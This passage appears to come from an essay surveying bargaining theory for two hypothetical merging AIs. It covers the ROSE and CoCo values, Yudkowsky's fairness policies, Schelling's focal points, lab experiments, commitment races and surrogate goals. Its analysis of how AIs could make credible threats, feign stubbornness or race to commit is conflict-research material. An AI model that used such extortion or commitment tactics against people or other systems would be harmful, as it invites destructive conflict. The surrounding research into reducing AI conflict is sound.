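Diffractor first tried changing the fallback. Under the CoCo value, each AI considers how its plan for failed talks will affect the deal, so if the talks did fail, B might have been better off with a different plan. Diffractor proposed using an equilibrium as the fallback instead, meaning a pair of plans in which each AI's plan is best for its own goal given the other's plan. The AIs would then share the gains over that fallback in the usual way.

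Suppose B would lose a hundredth of a tack by firing the weapon. B then has no reason to fire it if the talks fail, so the fallback stays at (45, 30) and Nash's rule gives (65, 70), the same as without the weapon.

But suppose firing the weapon brought B a hundredth of a tack, perhaps from scrap metal. B would then fire it, A's fallback would drop to 25, and the deal would move to (60, 80). This tiny change in B's payoff would leave A with 5 fewer clips and B with 10 more tacks, so B would benefit from developing a slight preference for destruction. If B neither gained nor lost anything by firing, it would be indifferent, and both fallbacks would be equilibria.

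Many games have several equilibria. In Chicken, the first driver swerves in one equilibrium and the second driver swerves in another. Diffractor preferred *correlated equilibria*, in which the parties can follow a shared random signal. These are easier to compute, and any mixture of two is also an equilibrium, so the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. However, this leaves a range of possible fallbacks, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them.

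### The ROSE value when one side can only pay

The ROSE value, Diffractor's later proposal, avoids the sudden jumps. It is easiest to understand when B can act and A can only pay. Suppose B has three options, with payoffs of (70, 30), (10, 40) and (−50, 35), and both AIs value payments at the same rate.

Left alone, B would choose (10, 40). The highest total is 100, from the first option. Under the CoCo value, B threatens the third option, which would put it 85 units ahead, and the division is (7.5, 92.5). If the AIs instead split the gains equally, starting from what B would choose alone, they get (35, 65). The ROSE value gives B the 40 units it could get without A's help, and A keeps the other 60. To achieve this, B takes the first option and A pays it 10 units, plus a trivial amount to make B prefer the deal. In general:

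B's payoff = the most B could get by itself

A's payoff = the highest joint total − B's payoff

In the earlier example, an official could withhold a $100,000 permit at no cost. The official receives a $50,000 bribe under the CoCo value and nothing under the ROSE value.

Diffractor proved that in this one-sided case, only the ROSE value meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
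- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- The parties reach the highest joint total.
- B never loses by gaining an option.
- Giving a party costless ways to destroy the other's payoff changes nothing.

Diffractor rejected the fourth condition for games in general, but it is more plausible here because A has no moves of its own and can only influence B by paying.

The proof builds up the game in four steps:

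1. Let B choose only between (70, 30) and a special button that gives (60, 40). B can guarantee itself 40, and A gets at least 60 whatever B does. Since the highest total is 100, the result has to be (60, 40).
2. Let B also destroy any amount of either AI's payoff. By the fifth condition, the result stays the same.
3. Add (10, 40) and (−50, 35). B could already produce both by pressing the button and destroying 50 units of A's payoff, or 110 of A's and 5 of its own. They are duplicates, so the result again stays the same.
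4. Remove the button and the power to destroy. B has lost options, so it can't get more than 40, but it can still get 40 by itself. B therefore gets exactly 40 and A gets 60. Only the three original options are left.

A reader objected that the ROSE value is hard on an honest baker. Once he has baked some bread, it is worth nothing to him unless he sells it, so the ROSE value sets the price at one cent. He could phone the customer before baking and agree on $1.01 for bread with $1 of ingredients. If there was only an even chance that she would want it, they could agree on $2.02, payable only if she did. Such agreements would cover his costs but leave him too little profit to make a living.

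The objection is serious because the formula treats a refusal to help like a threat to harm. In Kalai and Kalai's example of an action that costs one party $1 and brings the other $101, the first party ends up $50 ahead under the CoCo value, but under the ROSE value it only gets its dollar back. An AI with knowledge it couldn't use itself might get almost nothing for sharing it.

### The ROSE value when both sides can act

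To apply the ROSE value to A and B, we need to know what happens if only one of them fights. Suppose an AI that attacks while the other is still working captures both regions intact. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B works | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A works | (60, 80) | (0, 100) |
| A fights | (100, 0) | (45, 30) |

Both AIs again have plenty of energy for side payments. Diffractor imagines tossing a coin to decide which AI has the "initiative", meaning it commits to a plan first.

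If A goes first, it does best by committing to fight. B's best reply for itself is to fight back, which gives it 30. But the joint total is 100 if B keeps working and only 75 if it fights, so A could give B 30 to keep working and have 70 left. B then makes a better proposal, in which both AIs work, A still gets 70, and B gets the other 70 of the 140 total.

If B goes first, it also commits to fighting. A could get 45 by fighting back, but if A works instead, their total is 100, so B could give A 45 and keep 55. A then proposes that both work, with B getting 55 and A getting 85.

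The ROSE value is the average of the two cases, (77.5, 62.5). The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The amount that A can extract by going first is the largest value, over all A's plans, of

(highest joint total that B's reply can produce) − (highest payoff B can get for itself)

A's ROSE value is then

½ × (highest joint total overall) + ½ × (what A can extract − what B can extract)

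An AI may choose its plan at random, in which case the other sees the odds before replying but not the result.

The CoCo value of this game is also (77.5, 62.5), but B's weapon affects the two values differently. Suppose B fights and destroys 20 clips whatever A does. A can now get only 25 by fighting back, but the joint total if A works also falls, from 100 to 80. B can still extract only 55, so it gains nothing from the weapon. Under the CoCo value, however, the division would move to (67.5, 72.5).

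Similarly, the party that can block a project in Kohlberg and Neyman's example gets a ROSE value of 1, which is what it would get without bargaining. It got 3 when threats were binding.

Diffractor found a gap, however. Suppose the weapon fires only if A fights back. If A works, the joint total is still 100, but A can get only 25 by resisting. B can therefore extract 75, and the division becomes (67.5, 72.5), the same as under the CoCo value. Most real threats have this form, because an extortionist usually promises to do no harm if the victim gives in.

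The ROSE value still limits how much B can gain from making the weapon more destructive. Once the weapon can destroy 45 clips, A does no better by fighting back than by working for nothing, and the division stops changing at (55, 85). Threatening all 300 stored clips would gain B nothing more, whereas under the CoCo value it would reduce A's payoff to 20.

Diffractor also proved that small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in the ROSE value, and that each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself. But Diffractor found no equally convincing set of conditions that singles out the ROSE value when both sides can act.

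### Pure bargaining and the problem of several answers

If A and B can't make side payments, they can use Harsanyi's method, which finds weights that are consistent with the outcome those weights produce, but with the ROSE value in place of the CoCo value.

In a pure bargaining problem, each AI gets its fallback unless both agree on an outcome. An AI's best case is the most it could get without pushing the other below its fallback. At a *ROSE point*, the two AIs fall short of their best cases by the same amount after each shortfall is multiplied by that AI's weight.

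With fallbacks of zero, each AI's best case is 100. At (60, 80), A falls short by 40 and B by 20, so the ratio of A's weight to B's has to be 1/2. That is within the permitted range of 1/3 to 2, so (60, 80) is a ROSE point. So are (75, 50), where the ratio is 2, and (50, 83.3), where it is 1/3. A and B therefore still have to argue over which of the three to choose.

Diffractor suggested treating this argument as another bargaining problem. If the second round failed, each AI might expect to get no more than it would at its worst ROSE point, which is 50 clips for A and 50 tacks for B. With (50, 50) as the new fallback, the only ROSE point is (66.7, 66.7), which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Other cases might need more rounds. Diffractor expected each round to leave less in dispute but had not proved it.

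All three original points are at least as good for both AIs as tossing a coin to decide which one gets its best case. Diffractor recommends this comparison as a practical test for any deal, and the deals Nash's rule picks don't always pass it.

The baker does better if the two sides have to agree on a price. An item worth $5 to him and $13 to the buyer then sells for $9, which splits the gain equally. His income therefore depends on whether refusing to sell below a certain price counts as a move in the game. B's refusal to stop fighting unless A accepts its terms could count as a move too.

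The fallbacks affect the ROSE points only by limiting what each AI can demand. Suppose A would also lose its 300 stored clips if talks failed. B's best case would still be 100 tacks, so the three ROSE points would not move, whereas Nash's rule would give B everything. But if A's fallback was already limiting B's demands, lowering it changes the ROSE points. With war as the fallback, at (45, 30), B's best case is only 85 tacks and the one ROSE point is about (71.3, 57.5). If B's weapon cuts A's fallback to 25, B's best case rises to 91.7, and there are again three ROSE points, all worse for A.

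The condition for a ROSE point resembles the equal-sacrifice rule, under which Anbarci and his colleagues found that similar sides arm least. They explain that if the sides divide the gains over the fallback equally, a side that arms keeps the whole benefit of its stronger claim, while both sides share the loss from having less to divide. Under equal sacrifice, arming reduces a side's own best case and helps it only indirectly, by reducing the other's best case. Anbarci and his colleagues suggest that diplomats from well-armed countries who condemn threats may be helping to maintain a norm that makes arming less worthwhile. Their proof covers two equal sides and does not directly apply to the ROSE value, but it supports the idea that ignoring threats can save resources.

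### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Even if A knows what it considers fair, it still has to decide what to do when B demands more. If A always gives in, B will always demand more, but if A always refuses, two AIs with slightly different ideas of fairness will get nothing.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose you think payoffs of (12, 12) are fair, the other side proposes (11, 13), with your payoff listed first, and both get 8 if talks fail. You should refuse (11, 13), because accepting would reward the other side for its view of fairness. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because it is worse for both sides than (12, 12), so the other side gains nothing by disagreeing with you, and both still do better than 8.

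A later version uses probabilities. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should always accept $5 or more, and should accept a lower offer of q dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer can expect $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. The responder accepts $1 about 55% of the time, which gives the proposer an expected payoff of about $4.97. The exponent of 1.01 makes the proposer's expected payoff fall slightly as its offer gets worse. In an experiment Yudkowsky cites, people accepted offers of $4 79% of the time and offers of $1 20% of the time, so a proposer who offered $1 could expect $1.80.

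This policy could prevent a deadlock between an A that insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of (66.7, 66.7) and a B that insists on Nash's (60, 80). If A proposes its solution, B accepts slightly less than 90% of the time. A expects just under 60 clips, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B thinks fair. B expects about 60 tacks, which is much better than the zero it would get by always refusing.

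In Chicken, suppose going straight against a driver who swerves is worth 5, a fair arrangement is worth 2, and a crash is worth -100. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The aggressive driver then expects 1.85, less than the 2 from the fair arrangement. But the drivers still crash 3% of the time, and a crash between powerful AIs could be catastrophic.

Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can always reach the frontier and also remove every incentive to lie about one's goals. Yudkowsky's policy gives up a little of the joint gain to keep better incentives. In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed giving each party what the other considers fair for it. A would get the 60 clips B thinks A deserves, and B would get the 66.7 tacks A thinks B deserves, with no lottery. A commenter objected that neither party would lose anything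 by being stingy to the other, so even slight spite could do a lot of damage. *Cooperative Oracles* formalized Yudkowsky's original idea in a model where each player has a set of outcomes it considers fair.

The ROSE value can be derived in a similar way. In the game where A and B can both work or fight, each would rather go second. A can therefore insist that B deserves only 55, and B can insist that A deserves only 70. If each holds the other to that amount, they get (70, 55) and 15 units are left over. Splitting these equally gives the ROSE value of (77.5, 62.5).

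### Refusing threats is also a commitment

A refuses to pay because it expects B to respond by not making threats. But B could reason the same way and commit to its threat because it expects A to respond by paying. A commenter on Diffractor's post made this point about the game of Chicken, arguing that drivers can choose any policy, including going straight whatever happens, so one can't dismiss that policy as something only a car without a steering wheel would do.

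Yudkowsky replies that it matters where a commitment comes from. Nobody should refuse a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But if somebody designed a robot to reject anything below $9, people should offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time, since otherwise building such robots would be profitable. This policy deters B only if B expects A to follow it and considers that before committing.

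In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that we can rely on a fair policy of ignoring threats made only to extract concessions. Such a policy solves the problem if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side chooses its own policy in response. But an AI with this policy avoids making it depend on the other side's policy, so that the other side can't exploit it, and the other side may do the same. AIs also won't necessarily come to reason alike as they become more capable, because how well a bargaining method works depends on whom an AI expects to meet, and AIs may have to make high-stakes commitments before they are very good at bargaining. DiGiovanni still expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept fair ones.

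He also argues that an AI might refuse to take part in Yudkowsky's gradual compromise. In his example, an AI called Clippy expects an AI called Friendly to back down without a fight, and doesn't mind conflict much. If Clippy agreed to a procedure that prevents the worst conflicts, Friendly would have less to fear from making a bigger demand, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would if Clippy opted out, but Clippy would have to verify what that demand would have been.

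## The view that conventions and focal points settle the split

Each AI's best demand depends on what it expects the other to accept, which depends on what the other expects. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that most bargaining is circular in this way. He thought that parties often resolve the problem by settling on an outcome that stands out, even if for reasons unrelated to strength or fairness.

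Suppose A and B both get nothing without a deal. A would accept as few as 55 clips, and B as few as 60 tacks. Whatever outcome they are discussing, at least one of them would concede more to save the deal, and the other probably knows this. Schelling argued that they can stop only at a point where neither expects the other to concede further. That point needs a feature that distinguishes it from its neighbours, such as simplicity, symmetry or precedent. He called it a *focal point* and made the case for stopping there with the question "If not here, where?" A party that lowers its demand from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but if it goes down to 49%, the other side will expect it to keep conceding.

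Schelling tried the idea on an informal sample of people who couldn't communicate. He asked 40 of them to claim part of $100 and told them they would get nothing if their claim and a partner's added up to more than $100. Of the 40, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another problem, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map for their troops to occupy, and would have to fight unless the lines matched. Most people on both sides chose the river, while the 15 who didn't chose 14 different lines.

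The split that seems obvious can change with the details people are given. Schelling told pairs of people that one earned $100 a year and the other $150, and that they had to share a $25 tax bill. Twelve of 16 divided it in proportion to income, with the richer person paying $15. When he added information about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally.

A and B may need focal points even though they can talk to each other. Schelling argued that talks with a deadline always contain a last moment for changing an offer. Each side makes its final offer without seeing the other's, so the talks end in the same kind of guessing game that parties who can't talk would face. Either side can force this ending by refusing to agree earlier. If both can tell how the guessing game would turn out, neither has a reason to accept less beforehand than it would get then. This holds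 however fast the parties are, provided they are equally fast.

This argument also explains Nash's rule differently. Nash assumed that parties in symmetric positions would gain equally. Schelling replied that if two people expect to divide $100 into $80 and $20, and each knows that the other expects it, neither makes a mistake by agreeing to that split. In his view, symmetry is useful because it gives the parties one way to find the same answer. Nash's rule might appeal to game theorists for the same reason. But the philosopher Richard Braithwaite had already proposed a different mathematical solution, so even experts might not converge on one.

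### What would stand out to A and B

Several outcomes in the example have some claim to be obvious.

| Feature that stands out | Outcome (clips, tacks) |
|---|---|
| Each AI gets half of each region | (50, 50) |
| Each AI gets one whole region | (60, 80) |
| The product of the gains is largest | (60, 80) |
| The total number of items is largest | (60, 80) |
| Each AI gets the same number of items | (66.7, 66.7) |

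A and B can divide resources equally by measuring land or energy, without comparing utilities or even knowing each other's goals. But they would have to decide what counts as a resource, and an AI whose goal needed very little could still insist on half. Dividing each region in half also gives up the gains from merging, so no successor with positive weights on both goals would choose (50, 50).

A and B could instead treat the equal division as their disagreement point and bargain from there. Nash's rule would then give (62.5, 75) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give (65, 70), so they would need a second convention to choose between the rules.

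The effect of equal weights, which also look like a natural choice, depends on how B counts its tacks, so A and B would do better to look for an outcome that stands out and derive the weights from it. Schelling suggested that a sharp corner in the frontier would attract both parties and would probably be the Nash solution. The corner at (60, 80) fits this description. It is also easy to build into a successor, since a wide range of weights will produce it. A smoothly curved frontier would have no corner to attract both parties, and different weights would produce different outcomes.

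Treutlein thinks that bargaining rules with plausible axioms can serve as focal points, and suggests the Nash solution for agents that have to cooperate without communicating. On this view, A can follow Nash's axioms without believing they are fair, as long as it expects B to expect them to be used. This expectation is reasonable if both AIs learned about bargaining from the same human writing, but much less so if an alien civilization built one of them.

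### Dividing lottery tickets

The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues tested whether bargaining depends on anything besides preferences and options. Roth and Schoumaker (1982) describe three of these experiments in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*. Pairs of people bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each person had their own cash prize, which could differ from the other's, and each ticket gave them a 1% chance of winning it. If they didn't reach an agreement, neither won anything.

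The tickets solved the problem of measuring utility. Each person could only win the prize or get nothing, so we can set the utilities of those results at 1 and 0. Forty tickets then have a utility of 0.4, whatever the size of the prize and however much the person dislikes risk. Because the two positions are symmetric, both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give each person 50 tickets.

In the first experiment, people who knew only their own prize agreed to split the tickets very close to 50–50. When both people knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the person with the smaller prize got more tickets. This extra information should not have mattered under any theory based only on utilities and the disagreement point.

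One possible explanation was that knowing the prizes gave people new arguments. The second experiment tested this by stating the prizes in chips, which had a cash value. Some people knew how many chips the other person could win but not what those chips were worth. They could make the same arguments about chips that others had made about money, yet they still divided the tickets about equally. People apparently did not find equal numbers of chips important enough to compete with equal chances of winning. The same could be true of equal numbers of clips and tacks, which would weaken the case for (66.7, 66.7) as a focal point.

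Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied what each bargainer knew as pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. One person's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so a split of 20 and 80 tickets would give each an expected $4. Agreements clustered around two divisions, equal tickets and equal expected money. Which one a pair chose depended mainly on whether the person with the $5 prize knew both prizes. More talks failed when people weren't sure what the other side knew, as one would expect if agreement requires each side to predict the other's expectations.

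Roth and Schoumaker then changed people's expectations directly. They gave half of their 30 participants a $40 prize and half a $10 prize, and had each play 25 games. In each game, both people stated a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each person could repeat their own or accept the other's.

There were three groups of ten participants. Two of the groups unknowingly played the first 15 games against a computer. In one, the computer's play led them to expect a 20–80 division of the tickets, which gave equal expected money, and in the other it led them to expect 50–50. The third group played against each other throughout. For the last ten games, everyone played against people in their own group and could see how their opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

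When they reached agreement, people with the $40 prize got an average of 27.3% of the tickets in the 20–80 group, 49.7% in the 50–50 group and 43.2% in the group without a program. These differences showed no sign of fading over the ten games. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of its 50 games, compared with 15 of 50 in the group without a program, although a difference this size could be due to chance. The experiment was small, but it shows how the same bargaining problem can have several stable answers, depending on what people have learned to expect.

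Expectations matter in the same way for A and B. Suppose A holds out for (66.7, 66.7) and B for (60, 80). If A gives way, it gets 60 clips for certain. If it repeats its demand, it gets 66.7 clips when B gives way and nothing when B doesn't. A should therefore repeat its demand only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is below

(66.7 − 60) / 66.7 = 10%

For B, the limit is (80 − 66.7) / 80, or about 17%. Harsanyi assumed that the party with the lower limit would give way, which leads to the Nash solution of (60, 80). But either expectation about who will give way is self-fulfilling, so if both AIs confidently expect B to give way, B should do so, and they will end up with (66.7, 66.7).

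### How far the human evidence goes

Equal splits are common in bargaining experiments, but people may choose them because they like equality. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), therefore gives more attention to clues that don't affect anyone's payoff. People who follow these clues are probably trying to coordinate. This distinction matters for AIs because a system that cares only about paperclips doesn't value equality.

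In one set of experiments, two people saw a table with two valuable discs on it. Each had to claim one or both without knowing what the other would claim, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. Sometimes each person had one disc near their own side of the table, which suggested that each take the nearer one. When the discs were equally valuable, this clue raised people's expected earnings from 47% to 84% of the total available. When one disc was worth 6 and the other 5, earnings rose from 49% to 65%. When the values were 10 and 1, they rose only from 35% to 37%. An arbitrary clue helps much less when following it would give one side much less than the other.

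Such clues also matter less when people can negotiate. In another version, the two people had 90 seconds to make and change their claims, and could see each other's. They rarely left any discs unclaimed and usually kept the division as equal as possible. The positions of the discs mattered only when an equal division was impossible, and then they influenced who got the larger share. This suggests that A and B would first look for a deal on the frontier, then for some kind of equality, and only then for an arbitrary clue.

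A split based on what each side contributes can compete with an equal split. In an experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two people could pool their cards to make a set of four aces worth £10. Someone who held three of the aces could reasonably have asked for £7.50, but only 12% did, while 52% asked for £5 and 24% compromised on £6. Even the people with one ace asked for £5 about half the time. A convention of equal shares might therefore disadvantage an AI that supplies most of the resources for a merger.

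A related question is whether a party's fallback should change the split. Suppose two equally patient people are dividing 100, and one could leave and get 30 elsewhere. If they split the difference, sharing the gains over their fallbacks equally, that person gets 65. In Rubinstein's model of haggling, the option has no effect because the person already gets 50 by staying. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared these two predictions in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment*. They report that the prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless someone would actually use them did well against splitting the difference. This result fits Rubinstein's model, but it also fits a convention of equal shares that people abandon only when they have something better.

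### Sums or products

AIs that learn from human data might also learn human ideas about compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to choose the best of three health-care proposals affecting three groups of equal size. For example, the proposals might reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
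|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum of benefits, while proposal three has the largest product. Where the methods disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When Moore and colleagues added charts to make the numbers easier to compare, 67% to 76% matched the product. People who saw only the chart that showed each proposal's total as an area chose the product most often, even though that chart should have made the sum more attractive.

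People might simply have wanted to avoid neglecting one group, so Moore and colleagues also compared the product with two other rules: one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, and one that considers only the worst-off group. People preferred the product's choice when it differed from the choices of these rules. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, also favoured the product over the sum.

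This evidence supports the Nash product as a convention that humans and human-trained AIs might both find natural. But the participants judged other people's shares and had nothing to gain themselves. All three groups also received benefits in the same units, so the study didn't test the main advantage of Nash's rule for A and B, that it doesn't need common units. Evidence from people with something at stake points the same way. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues had people play the same bargaining game repeatedly with changing partners. According to Moore and colleagues, it was harder to steer them to the outcome with the largest sum than to other solutions.

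### When two reasonable conventions meet

A focal point helps only if both sides see the same one. Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 by training simple learning agents separately and then pairing them up.

Two of their four games had a single obvious way to cooperate. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better when neither betrays than when both do. The other was a grid game in which agents collected coins and could hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. Agents that had not played each other before usually cooperated in both games.

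The other two games allowed several reasonable forms of cooperation. One was a repeated version of the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the other was a new coin game. In the coin game, some coins could be collected only if both agents reached them together. Always collecting these gave the highest total but favoured one agent. A rule that also gave weight to equality would let the disadvantaged agent take some other coins for itself.

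Stastny and colleagues gave a pair of agents a score of 1 if they did as well as possible by at least one of the two rules, and 0 if cooperation failed completely. In the new coin game, the pair scored 0.12 when the first agent maximised the total and the second also valued equality. With the rules swapped, the pair scored 0.92. The game gave the two agents unequal positions, so a mismatch was presumably harmless when each agent's rule favoured the other. In the bad cases, an agent could mistake its partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punish it.

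The proposed remedy was to give an agent a set of acceptable rules instead of a single rule. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from its own set. It punishes its partner only for behaviour it can't explain as a disagreement about fairness. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making only the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making only the first flexible raised it to 0.91. In the simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

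Flexible agents are easy to exploit, so each developer would like its own system to be rigid and everyone else's to be flexible. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principles to use, for example by debating the axioms behind the bargaining rules. A and B could hold such a debate, but A would have a reason to argue for the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms and B for Nash's.

### Conventions and strength

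Someone who thinks strength sets the terms can reply that conventions often come from past strength, and one of Schelling's own examples supports this. After considering many complicated formulas for funding the United Nations' relief agency in the 1940s, governments settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. It was the simplest formula imaginable, and also the one the United States preferred.

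In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Robert Sugden suggested that the superpowers followed a tacit rule during the Cold War, with each conceding to the other in the other's sphere of influence. The United States did not act when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union retreated at the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The rule may have worked as a focal point, but each side's sphere presumably depended on where it was already strong. Similarly, giving A and B one region each is an obvious solution if neither holds any land yet, but if A already controlled 70% of both regions, that division would probably be the more obvious starting point. Schelling noted that bargainers are strongly drawn to the status quo.

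A strong party can also reject a convention that gives it less than it expects to get by fighting. If war would destroy a quarter of the output and A has a 60% chance of winning, both AIs prefer every outcome in the table of focal points to war. If A has a 90% chance, it expects 67.5 clips from war and would reject all of those outcomes.

Within those limits, however, relative strength doesn't determine the exact split. If A is stronger and demands 75 clips, B still needs a reason to believe that A won't accept 70. The odds of victory could provide one. Schelling observed that long negotiations often end in shares proportional to some simple quantity. A 60% chance of victory suggests a 60–40 division, just as incomes of $150 and $100 suggested a $15–$10 division of the tax. Alexander's proposal to merge on 60–40 terms may be more convincing as a focal point than as a calculation of what each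 side could win.

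## Whether a threat would be carried out

A convention can settle the split only among deals that both AIs prefer to a breakdown, so A and B still need to know what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose that firing B's weapon would destroy 20 of A's clips, and that once the talks have failed, B expects 30 tacks from an ordinary war but only 25 if it also fires the weapon. If B is free to choose at that point, it won't fire, and if A knows this, A can ignore the threat. With enough energy for side payments, A then gets 77.5 and B gets 62.5. If B has bound itself to fire, the disagreement point is (25, 25) and each AI gets 70. B gains 7.5 from this commitment, even though carrying it out would leave B with fewer tacks than an ordinary war.

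In *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, Mao (1993) considered what happens if each side can decide whether to bind itself to its threat. In three versions of this game, two players reach essentially the same result as in Nash's game. So A and B don't need Nash's umpire, as long as each can commit when it wants to. If B can't commit, it can make only threats that it would have a reason to carry out anyway.

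A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* suggested that the disagreement point should be what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. Nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents, so the commenter proposed assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the results of those failures. That might work for AIs that bargain often, but A and B may merge only once.

### How well AIs could bind themselves

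People find it hard to make this kind of threat believable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI might commit itself to such a threat by changing its own code. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, suggests in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that AIs could also deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. For example, B could hand its weapon to a simple machine that fires if the AIs haven't merged by a certain date. A would find this machine much easier to inspect than B itself, just as Dai expected merging AIs to find a new successor easier to check than each other.

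But A would also have to rule out a hidden way for B to switch the machine off, which might mean inspecting B after all. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that proving how a representative makes its decisions seems to require a lot of transparency. They prefer commitments that others can check afterwards from a party's actions, because courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce them. Such enforcement works better for promises than for threats, because if the talks fail and B doesn't fire, A has no reason to complain and no court is likely to punish B.

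### Threats that start during the talks

A party may also carry out a threat to help it win the negotiation. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, recover Nash's solution in repeated games where the parties can sign binding contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's original game.

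An earlier paper, *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007), gives a detailed model of this kind. Two parties play the same game repeatedly while they negotiate. Either can accept the other's offer at any time, and a contract then fixes what both do in all later rounds. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is stubborn, meaning it follows a preset plan, such as making the same demand and taking the same hostile action in every round. Rational parties pretend to be stubborn and wait for each other to give in.

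Suppose the payoffs for A and B are now amounts per round. A holds out for 77.5, which would leave B with 62.5, and B holds out for 70, which would leave A with 70. Each stands to gain 7.5 per round if the other gives in. If B doesn't fire, they get (45, 30) while they wait. A then loses 25 per round compared with giving in, and B loses 32.5, so B is under more pressure to give in. If B fires in every round, they get (25, 25). A then loses 45 per round and B loses 37.5, so A is under more pressure. B has a reason to keep firing, even though this lowers its own payoff from 30 to 25, because stopping would reveal that it isn't stubborn.

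Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance that a party is stubborn shrinks towards zero, each party can guarantee itself almost exactly what it would get under Nash's theory. It does this by demanding that amount and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other gives in. Since the two amounts together lie on the frontier, the parties lose very little by waiting.

The 2007 result needs several assumptions:

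- The parties know each other's payoffs and discount the future at the same rate.
- They can see each other's actions, including the odds when a party acts at random.
- They can sign an enforceable and efficient contract at any time.
- Each might be stubborn in exactly the way Nash's theory recommends.
- Stubborn parties announce their plans truthfully at the start.

A merger fits the assumption about contracts, because the successor takes over all later decisions. Other parts of the model fit A and B less well. B can destroy A's 300 stored clips only once, so it couldn't use them to keep up the pressure from round to round. A war that one AI wouldn't survive would also end the waiting. If A can read B's code, B can't pretend to be stubborn and would have to make itself stubborn, which again requires a commitment.

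### Racing to commit

AIs that can bind themselves to demands may each want to commit first. Suppose A and B can't make side payments and would agree on (65, 70) if neither had committed. Each can bind itself to accept no less than 84 of its own product. The other would get slightly more by accepting this demand than it would expect from war.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 84 tacks |
|---|---|---|
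| A stays flexible | (65, 70) | (48, 84) |
| A commits to 84 clips | (84, 32) | (45, 30) |

If A knows that B has committed, A should accept 48 clips, since it expects only 45 from fighting. If B is still flexible, A should commit and get 84. The same is true for B, so whichever system commits first and lets the other know gets the better deal. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they fight, and both do worse than they would have under either deal.

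With these payoffs, A should commit unless it thinks B is at least 86% likely to commit too. For B, the threshold is 87.5%. If they choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which A commits 87.5% of the time and B commits 86% of the time, so they go to war about three quarters of the time.

An AI that has already learned of another's commitment will adapt to it, so each AI has a reason to commit before it has looked closely at the other or thought carefully about bargaining. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The order that matters is the order in which the AIs learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but one defines bullying by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

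An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough, because others could exploit an AI known to back down. A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an AI not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and afterwards thought only that the proposal might stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

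### Aiming threats at something harmless

Even if AIs can't stop threats or races, they might make failed talks less destructive. Baumann proposes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an AI adopt a *surrogate goal*, something it didn't care about before, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If A minds the sphere as much as the loss of 20 clips, B can threaten to make a sphere instead of firing its weapon. A gives in as often as before, but if the talks fail and B makes the sphere, A expects 45 clips instead of 25.

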